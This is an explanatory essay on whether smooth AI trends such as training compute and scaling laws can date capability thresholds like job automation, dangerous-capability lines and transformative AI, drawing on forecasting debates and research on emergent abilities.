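# Smooth AI trends and the dating of capability thresholds

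## Trends, thresholds and the steps between them

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Much of it starts from trends that have run smoothly for years, above all the growth in the computing that developers use to train their largest models. A forecaster can use that growth to estimate how much computing the largest training run will use two years from now, but cannot say whether the resulting model will replace a paralegal. That replacement is a threshold event, meaning that it occurs once some ability reaches a certain level, and the computing trend does not show where that level is. Forecasters disagree about whether they can still use the trend to date such events.

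### How far the compute trend reaches

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Trends in AI* (2026) is a page of running estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

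At fivefold growth per year, compute increases 25-fold in two years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the yearly rate is fourfold to sixfold, which gives a two-year increase of 16-fold to 36-fold. The largest run in its records, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run two years further along the trend would use about 10²⁸ FLOP. There may be enough electricity for a run of that size. In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI calculated that the data center campuses then under discussion for 2030 could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

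The trend could still slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of past growth, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach their longest economical length, about nine months, by around 2027. The leading companies have also been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI notes that once they hold a much larger share of the total, their growth will depend on how fast the total grows. If their training compute then grew only as fast as sales of new AI chips, about 2.5-fold a year, it would increase by a factor of about 6 in two years instead of 25, and the forecast would be too high by 0.6 of an order of magnitude. That error is significant, but a forecaster can identify its source and roughly estimate its size in advance.

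Developers improve AI models by using more compute and by finding better methods, which reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers call this second kind of improvement a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. A run with ten times the compute of a 2024 run, and methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute.

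Effective compute is much harder to project. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, but its range runs from no fall at all to a fiftyfold one. If training compute rises 25-fold over two years, effective compute grows 900-fold at the central estimate, 25-fold at the bottom of the range and more than 60,000-fold at the top. There may also be no single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to one design change, the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer that most leading models now use. At small scales the total gain was far smaller. Efficiency seems to have improved in occasional jumps, mostly benefiting those who could afford large training runs.

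### Four steps from compute to an event

Between the compute and the paralegal lie four steps:

1. from compute to loss, which is a model's average error at predicting text;
2. from loss to a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers;
3. from benchmark score to ability at real work;
4. from ability at real work to the event.

The step from compute to loss has the best formula. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and the lower the probability it gave the actual next piece, the higher its loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of compute, model size or data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the typical form as L(C) = αC^(−β), where C is an input such as compute, L is the part of the loss that further training can remove, and α and β are constants that researchers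 fit to already-trained models. If β were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut that part of the loss by about 11%, regardless of the starting point. Developers use these laws to decide how to divide a budget between a larger model and more data.

No law firm hires or fires on the strength of a model's loss, though, so the forecaster has to go on to scores. The usual formula for this step is the logistic curve, also known as a sigmoid, which climbs in an S-shape from 0% to 100%:

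score = 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

The variable x is the forecaster's measure of the input, often the logarithm of compute. The midpoint m is the value of x at which the score is 50%. The slope k sets how steeply the curve climbs around the midpoint. The table uses an invented benchmark with m = 26 and k = 2, where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | x | Log-odds, k(x − m) | Score |
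|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 24 | −4 | 2% |
| 10²⁵ | 25 | −2 | 12% |
| 10²⁶ | 26 | 0 | 50% |
| 10²⁷ | 27 | 2 | 88% |
| 10²⁸ | 28 | 4 | 98% |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. A score of 88% means about 7.4 successes for each failure, and the logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, k, to the log-odds, so the curve is a straight line on that scale. The increases are uneven in percentage points, with the first tenfold increase in the table adding 10 points and the next adding 38.

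A forecaster can also solve the formula for x. A score of 90% on this benchmark requires x = m + ln(9)/k, or about 27.1. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, developers now at 10²⁶ FLOP would reach that level in about 19 months. This gives a date for the score, but m and k contain no information about which score, if any, corresponds to being able to do a paralegal's work.

The record of these fits is mixed. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) fitted logistic curves to the results of weaker models and tested the curves' predictions on stronger models. Predictions for whole benchmarks, one order of magnitude of compute ahead, were off by 6 percentage points on average. Predictions were less accurate for single tasks, and for benchmarks on which every model in the fit scored poorly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho,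 2025) tested existing data for a different pattern, a straight-line relation between loss and suitably transformed task performance, and found a close fit in only 39% of cases.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training, the further tuning a developer applies after the main training run, can also shift scores substantially with no change in the compute of that run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing while a model is in use.

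No formula for predicting ability at real work from benchmark scores has even a mixed record. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer or a grader can mark quickly, and most work is messier. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks built from paid digital work. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but conclude that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its index of benchmark results.

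The time horizon is one measure in units closer to work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes it as the time people take to complete the software tasks that a model solves with 50% probability (some forecasters use 80%). A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In a paper from the evaluation group METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are rapidly improving at the skills that AI research requires, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

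The last step, from ability to event, depends heavily on people who do not build AI. A law firm's partners, for example, have to trust the system, decide who answers for its mistakes and reorganize the office around it. The job also changes. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that a worker whose tasks go to AI may turn to the tasks that remain, so a forecaster who reduces a job to one activity and asks when AI can do it will tend to date the loss of the job too early.

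This delay has varied widely in the past. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, notes that productivity gains in American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory, and replacing a paralegal probably falls somewhere between the two.

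Some forecasts skip the steps between a trend and a capability threshold. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* extrapolated the trend in effective compute several years ahead, to a level meant to represent an automated AI researcher. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) objects that estimates of how much compute it takes to match the best human researchers can only be based on "vibes". The compute projection may well be right, but the claim that this much compute would produce an automated AI researcher needs separate evidence.

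### Three kinds of threshold event

The automation of a job is the most familiar kind of threshold event, and it needs all four steps. A student about to pay for paralegal training wants a date because the course has to earn back its cost in later years. Employers want one before they sign leases or cut back on junior hiring, and governments want one before they redesign schools or unemployment insurance. Governments can act a little late because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, labor and education policy can respond to effects already visible in the economy, which leaves more time to observe and adjust. The student can't wait for those effects, having already paid the tuition by the time they appear.

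A dangerous-capability line is a level of ability, named in a company policy or a law, at which stricter safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies of this type, and the abilities that cause concern include cyberattacks and biological research. The last step, adoption, adds almost no delay for these lines, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous once it exists, perhaps while it is still inside the company that trained it. Developers therefore want to know in advance when a model will cross the line, because security and safeguards take time to build and have to be in place first. Regulators want to know so that they have tests and staff ready.

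Lawmakers can avoid the dating problem by setting the threshold in compute instead, though they lose some assurance that it marks the point of danger. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that pose "systemic risks". It is easy to project when models will cross a compute threshold. The first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP dates from February 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates to about 30 notable ones by the start of 2027. But Sarma and colleagues call such thresholds crude, because the same compute can produce different abilities and because developers may train models to just below the limit.

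Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters often use a definition that is easier to check, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or AI that can automate research. National governments, security planners and funders of safety research want a date because their projects take years to produce results. A ten-year research program is a poor choice if transformative AI is four years away. Nobody knows how much effective compute transformative AI would take, so some forecasters put a probability distribution over the amount.

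Forecasts depend heavily on how the target is worded. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to use the machines, the median date for even odds was 2116.

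## The objection, premise by premise

Suppose two forecasters agree on every figure in the compute trend and disagree about the paralegal. One thinks that a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP could do the job. The other thinks it would take 10²⁹. More data on training runs can't settle the dispute, because both of them expect the same runs on the same dates. The objection to dating events from trends is a general version of this case:

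1. The events that people plan for are threshold crossings.
2. A trend gives the date at which compute or loss will reach a given level.
3. To date a crossing, a forecaster also needs the threshold's position in the trend's own units, such as FLOP.
4. The trend does not supply that position.

Therefore the trend alone does not date the event.

The conclusion follows, but it is narrow because the word "alone" leaves room for a forecaster who learns the threshold's position from another source. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether anyone can do that.

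The claim that events are threshold crossings best fits single decisions, such as whether a law firm replaces its paralegal. Across a whole country, thousands of firms with different standards would switch at different times, so employment would fall gradually. In a 2021 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that people will also smooth AI's impact by filling in for whatever it cannot yet do. But even if the change is gradual, a forecaster still has to know where the firms' thresholds lie to predict when paralegal employment will fall.

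Trends can also stop. Processor clock speeds stalled in the 2000s and airliner speeds in the 1970s, mostly because more speed was no longer worthwhile, and the earlier curves showed no sign of this. But the objection doesn't depend on trends stopping. It is that even if the compute trend continues, nobody can date the event without knowing the threshold.

The need for a position is plain arithmetic. If training compute is C₀ today and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches a threshold T after t years, where

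t = log(T/C₀)/log(g)

Epoch AI publishes good estimates of C₀ and g. Without T there is no t.

The premise that the trend does not supply T has exceptions. When a law sets its threshold in FLOP, T is in the statute. Games are nearly an exception too, because Elo ratings, which score players by their results against each other, put people and programs on one scale. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that for Go he would extrapolate the programs' ratings to estimate the crossover point.

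Even so, hardly anyone predicted when AI would beat the top human Go players. In another of the 2021 conversations, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky recalls nobody predicting in 2014 that it would happen within two years. Christiano attributes this to Go passing from individual programmers to a large team at the AI company DeepMind, so a forecaster would have needed to know how ratings responded to spending. Knowing the threshold helps forecasters date the crossing only if the trend holds, and legal work doesn't even have an Elo rating to track.

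### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the objection was about missing insights and had little to do with compute. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) answered researchers who said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, was decades away. He argued that to know this, they would have to know which insights were missing and how hard each would be to find. After each breakthrough, they still wouldn't know how many more they needed.

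The essay's historical evidence is striking but selective. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a sustained chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before running one. Yudkowsky grants that other people said "decades" and were right, but says both situations felt the same to the people in them. These cases are evidence against trusting experts' sense of how difficult a problem is, which is a weaker guide than a measured trend.

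Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of prominent researchers for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. Only two replied, after a silence, although people on the panel had spoken confidently about AI decades ahead. One answer was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50% to 60%. A new method reached about 70% within months, though the prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote.

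The title of Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room. Students on their own reacted 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted 10% of the time. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave. Yudkowsky predicted that no AI result would make it socially safe to react to AGI, because people could always dispute what the result meant. His prediction has held up fairly well. Researchers had said that one sign that would convince them was an AI that seemed smart in conversation. ChatGPT seems smart to many of its users, and they still argue about whether it counts.

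Expert opinion has also stayed murky, as predicted, even though the forecasts have moved. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys conducted one year apart. Researchers who knew roughly where the threshold was would not have needed to revise their forecasts by that much.

By 2021 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had shown how much scaling could achieve, and the argument turned to trends. Yudkowsky told Christiano that GPT-3 could be called a forerunner of all kinds of things but was below the "social-transformation threshold". He compared such thresholds to the one in a nuclear pile. If each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows without limit. A physicist who did not know that the threshold was 1 could plot this number rising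 smoothly and fail to foresee the runaway reaction.

Christiano expected AI to become useful gradually in each field until its output was comparable to people's, and wanted to extrapolate to that point. To measure progress, he suggested tracking how much compute a given task needs, or how much revenue AI earns for a fixed investment. Yudkowsky doubted that these measures tracked anything important, and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" They then tried to frame a bet about Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap in two years. They could not agree on terms.

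Coding assistants have since improved through many releases, which fits Christiano's picture of a gradual path. It is less clear that anyone in 2021 could have predicted from that path when a company would need fewer programmers.

Ganguli and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that loss over a broad range of text was predictable, while specific abilities were not. One of their examples was three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got it right less than 1% of the time, a 13-billion-parameter model 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80% of the time. Researchers have since disputed whether such abilities arrive suddenly. Forecasters have also become better at predicting some benchmark scores from compute, as Epoch AI's tests showed. That helps with the step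 from loss to scores, but the steps from scores to events are about as hard to predict as before.

Some skeptics of scaling went further in 2024, pointing out that scaling laws cover only loss and that no similar law guarantees that new abilities will keep appearing. If models can only learn tasks that their training data contain, some thresholds may be unreachable with any amount of compute, and T would then have no finite value. The same skeptics doubted that models and their training data would keep growing much longer, though they expected training compute to keep rising for the time being, as it has. Their point about abilities doesn't depend on either forecast.

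### Three strengths of the objection

People who make this objection can mean quite different things by it, and an answer to one may be useless against another.

The mildest version is that the threshold is fixed but unknown. Perhaps a model could do the paralegal's work at some level between 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ FLOP, given today's methods. A forecaster can reply by spreading probability over that range and using the trend to convert those probabilities into probabilities for dates. The dispute is then over how wide the range should be and what evidence could narrow it. Yudkowsky rejects one popular source of evidence, comparison with the human brain, as matching "an unknown key to an unknown lock".

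A harder problem is that the threshold moves. As methods and post-training improve, a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP this year may fall to 10²⁷ in a year or two. In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky reports asking people on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week what had once stretched the whole neural-network research community. The most common answer was five years.

Suppose a forecaster somehow knows that the job needs 100 times today's largest training run, using today's methods. If the requirement then falls by a factor h each year, the waiting time becomes

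t = log(100)/(log(g) + log(h))

With compute growing fivefold a year, the wait is 2.9 years if methods don't improve. It is 1.4 years if the compute required falls sixfold a year, the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and ten months if it falls fiftyfold, the top of that estimate's range. So a forecaster who knew today's threshold exactly would still be uncertain by about two years. A probability distribution over raw FLOP doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it becomes outdated as methods improve. The forecaster needs a measure that accounts for better methods, such as effective compute or direct test results, and has to keep re-estimating it.

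In the most damaging version of the objection, the event has no definite threshold. "Can do a paralegal's work" covers drafting, filing, chasing clients and noticing when something looks wrong. One model may draft better than any paralegal but miss an odd-looking invoice, while another catches the invoice but drafts poorly. Reasonable law partners could disagree about whether either model can do a paralegal's work.

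*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes a related complaint about measurement, comparing AI ability to ability at football. Running speed and height have proper scales, but no scale shows how much better Zinedine Zidane was than an average professional. Similarly, benchmark scores usually put models in the right order, but equal steps in score need not be equal steps in ability. For example, the essay argues that two well-known charts, one showing AI improving steadily and the other curving sharply upward, are essentially the same picture with the vertical axis stretched.

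A threshold can still be dated after the axis is stretched. If a firm will buy any system that scores 80% on the firm's own test, the purchase date is the same whether the step from 70% to 80% was large or small. Dating a threshold is difficult when no single score decides the matter, as with the paralegal. The forecaster then has no defined event to assign probabilities to, and a better measure of inputs doesn't help. The forecaster has to substitute a question that has an answer, such as the year in which American law firms will employ half as many paralegals as now, though this may not be quite what the student choosing a course wanted to know.

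An earlier survey, cited in the 2017 essay, also got answers that differed by decades depending on the wording of the question, as the 2023 survey did. One group of researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A second group, asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, gave 121 years. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people were making up numbers. Readers of the essay suggested instead that the second group, having first estimated dates for several particular occupations, may have chosen a later date for all occupations to stay consistent with those estimates.

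But vague definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition. People probably disagree about where a threshold lies as well as what it is.

### What a disagreement is worth in years

If the threshold exists, the cost of not knowing its place is easy to calculate. Take two candidate positions, T₁ and T₂, and subtract one waiting time from the other. Today's compute cancels out, leaving

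gap in dates = log(T₂/T₁)/log(yearly growth)

The two forecasters at the start of this section disagreed by a factor of 100. Their dates are 3.3 years apart if the relevant measure grows fourfold a year, and 2 years apart if it grows tenfold. The table gives the gap for other cases.

| Yearly growth | Tenfold disagreement | Hundredfold disagreement | Millionfold disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15.1 |
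| 4-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 30-fold | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

The fivefold row matches Epoch AI's estimate for training compute. The 30-fold row combines that estimate with the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, so it is the central case for effective compute. At that rate, two people who disagree by a factor of a million about what an event requires are about four years apart on its date. Fast growth makes the objection much less important in practice, at least to someone planning over decades. A gap of two years would still matter a great deal to a developer that needs eighteen months to secure its systems against theft.

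The formula assumes constant growth between the two thresholds. If training compute grew fivefold a year up to 10²⁸ FLOP and only 2.5-fold a year after that, forecasters with thresholds at 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ would be five years apart instead of three. If growth stopped in between, only the forecaster with the lower threshold would have a date. The objection therefore matters most when the trend is slowing.

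### Jumps, distance and information

The objection is compatible with smooth AI progress, though people often assume otherwise. A smoothly rising quantity can cross a threshold, as one did in the nuclear pile. On the measures that exist, AI progress has mostly been smooth. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman cites the research group AI Impacts, which collected historical data to look for sudden leaps in technology. Nuclear weapons stood out as an extreme case. Measurable progress in hardware and software, including game ratings and loss on defined benchmarks, has been quite continuous. Yudkowsky replies to this kind of evidence that smooth measures need not lead to smooth effects on the world, which may be true but needs evidence of its own.

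An unknown threshold is not necessarily a distant one. In 2017 Yudkowsky was using the argument against people who were sure that AGI was far away, but it works equally well against people who are sure that it is near. One reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the one that finally shows the 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls and the chance of a 1 within the next ten rolls is 40%. Someone who has no idea when the 1 will come can still give a sensible probability if they know how many sides the die has, but nobody knows the equivalent number for AI.

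Trends also provide information about events they can't date. If ability rises with effective compute and developers pass a given level without the event happening, the threshold isn't at that level, unless people have been slow to notice or adopt what the models can do. Yudkowsky remarks that statistics from a thousand Earths might show which milestones reliably come ten years before AGI. Forecasters have only one Earth, so they must rely on what hasn't happened so far and on comparisons with sufficiently similar events.

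They can also give conditional dates. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about two years and 10³⁰ in about five. An employer who thinks AI could do the paralegal's job with an amount of compute between those levels, even if methods don't improve, has good reason not to sign a ten-year lease on the assumption that the office will stay the same size.

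## Whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to

If an ability improves steadily with compute, a forecaster can estimate when it will reach a given level, but there is no trend to extrapolate if the ability stays at chance level until just before the threshold. Since 2022, researchers have argued over how often language models gain abilities this suddenly, and whether the jumps reflect changes in the models or only the way their performance is scored.

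### The evidence from 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. As compute increases, scores on a test of such an ability stay near chance and then rise well above it. They concluded that extrapolating from the scores of smaller models could not predict such an ability.

One of their examples was arithmetic, where Ganguli and colleagues had already described GPT-3's sudden improvement. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, GPT-3's scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did not rise until about 10²³ FLOP.

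Another example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning that misled people who knew the models well. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in the model's basic design and suggested building one that processes text in both directions. But more compute was enough for Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3 and beat chance after training with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

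The amount of compute at which scores rose depended on the model as well as the task. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before its scores rose on the same arithmetic tasks, a gap equal to a year's growth in training compute at the current rate. Wei and colleagues also list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a mid-sized PaLM model beat chance but the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, even though those models had used more compute. They suggest that better training data and differences in design are likely reasons.

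### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has L steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p. If errors on different steps are independent, then

chance of completing the task = p^L

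A model that is 90% accurate on each step of a 50-step task completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it does so 60% of the time.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the ability was missing until accuracy passed 90% or so and then appeared suddenly. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.5% success rate will score zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time, which makes it look the same as a model that can't do the task at all.

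Schaeffer and colleagues then found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had listed on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the scoring rules produced the jumps, but it doesn't mean that 92% of the jumps would vanish under other rules, because nobody rescored all of them.

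The jumps disappeared in the cases the researchers could rescore. For GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems, they counted how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) would have to change to make each answer right. By this count, the models improved smoothly with size. When the researchers made the tests larger, even the smallest models got some answers right under the strict rule. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

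"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also shows that the choice of measure can create an apparent jump. It describes image models whose error in reproducing pictures fell smoothly as the models got larger. When a picture counted as reproduced only if the error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models' loss on the correct answers was already falling at sizes where the scores were flat. But they said this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

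### Jumps that survive finer scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared their loss with their results on 12 sets of test questions. On eight sets, results improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually.

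For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring rule was responsible. The probability that models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but it got no better than 0.75, the value for a model that gives all four options equal probability, so the early improvement did not show that the models could identify correct answers.

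A loss threshold looks like just what a forecaster needs, since loss is the quantity that scaling laws predict best. With the amount of training data fixed, Du and colleagues write the loss of a model with N parameters as L∞ + (N₀/N)^a, where L∞ is the part of the loss that a larger model cannot remove, and N₀ and a are fitted constants. The loss reaches a threshold η when

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/a)

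The scaling law gives every term on the right except η. Du and colleagues found η by testing models on both sides of it, which nobody can do for an ability that no model has yet shown. Another developer also cannot simply reuse the figure of 2.2, because loss values from different training data are not directly comparable.

Small errors in η also matter a great deal. In the earlier scaling-law example, the removable part of the loss falls by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster who sets the threshold for that part 10% too low will therefore overestimate the compute required by a factor of about eight and predict a date 1.3 years too late.

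Continuous measures can also be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on popular multiple-choice benchmarks. On a set of science questions, they first measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. The correlation between this probability and compute was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other answer choices, the share fell to about 40%. The probabilities of particular wrong answers go up and down as models grow, so a forecaster has to predict those too. Switching to the Brier score did not solve the problem. All three researchers who wrote the "mirage" paper also worked on this study, and its result limits how much forecasters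 can expect from a better scoring rule.

Chance also affects whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell an effect of size from luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to do addition. The models at each size differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the starting values and the order of the training data. They were trained on problems of up to 35 digits and tested on problems of 40. At many sizes, some models did well and the rest did badly, with a clear split between the two groups. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error. As size increased, the share of successful models rose fairly gradually. A researcher who trained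 only one model per size might have seen a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

They found a similar split in a real language model. They reset part of a small Qwen2.5 model 80 times, with different seeds, and retrained each copy on a mixture of news text and exam questions. Some copies scored near zero and others at or above chance. The failing copies had not learned to give an answer in multiple-choice form, so the split reflects familiarity with the exam format more than knowledge.

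*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows such changes within a single training run. It uses the Pythia models, which researchers trained with ten seeds at each size and saved at regular intervals. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten did at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed. In the plotted run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

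The researchers traced the leap to changes in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. When they copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the leap, it gained most of the ability. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model, although the task was very simple.

Changes like these may not show up in the overall loss, which is an average over many kinds of text. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found that sudden gains on particular groups of examples often occur during training while the overall loss falls smoothly.

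It is unclear how far the findings about seeds apply to the largest models, because nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of one. Larger models learned the tasks in these experiments more reliably. But a frontier model may be just large enough for some harder task, as the small models were for addition, and its developer will probably train it only once. Even a forecaster who knew that half of all runs at that size would gain the ability would not know whether the next model will have it.

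People can also produce a jump in scores by using a model differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. A flat record of scores may therefore reflect how people prompted the models.

### What a smooth measure is worth to a forecaster

A smooth quantity underlying a sudden jump in ability can help to date the jump, but only if someone was measuring that quantity beforehand. For example, suppose today's models get 90% of steps right on a 50-step task, and a user needs them to complete the whole task 50% of the time. That requires a per-step accuracy of 98.6%, so the error rate has to fall from 10% to 1.4%. If every tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate, this takes about 2.9 orders of magnitude of compute, or roughly four years at the current rate.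 A forecaster who knew only the success rate on the whole task, now 0.5%, would have had no basis for this estimate.

The forecaster in this example has scores for individual steps from several generations of models and knows how many steps the task has. If the task turned out to have 100 steps, the date would move back by 1.4 years. Researchers can often work out these details for a benchmark, and forecasters who fit S-shaped curves to scores rely on a similar record. But nobody has an agreed list of steps for a paralegal's job, let alone several years of accuracy figures for each one.

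The formula can also mislead when some steps are much harder than others. If 49 steps have 99.9% accuracy and one has 10%, the average accuracy is about 98%, so the formula predicts a success rate of 38%. The true rate is below 10%. Progress then depends almost entirely on the hard step, which has little effect on the average. Models that notice and correct their own mistakes would do better than the formula predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged in their 2023 paper that errors are not independent, and used the formula as an approximation.

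Measurements inside a model may sometimes give earlier warning of a new ability than its scores do. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their seeds and recorded when each learned to copy from earlier repetitions in a text. An internal component known to be necessary for this skill appeared a median of 975 training steps before the skill did, or about 15% of the training run. Its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained the skill. A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, and the models' early behavior on the task did not predict the timing.

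Howe fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on two new setups. The skill appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20 runs. Howe designed an artificial language in which the component was useful for another purpose. In that language, the component appeared in all ten models prevented from learning the skill, so relying on it alone would have produced ten false alarms. Combining it with a second signal removed the false alarms. The method therefore depends on knowing how a skill works inside a model, which nobody knows for legal work or cyberattacks.

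Howe's data also give a rough idea of how much luck affects a date. The slowest model needed 1.31 times as many training steps as the fastest. If the same ratio held for compute at the frontier, the difference would equal about two months of growth. That is small compared with the other uncertainties, but the estimate excludes models that never learned the task, such as the smallest Pythias.

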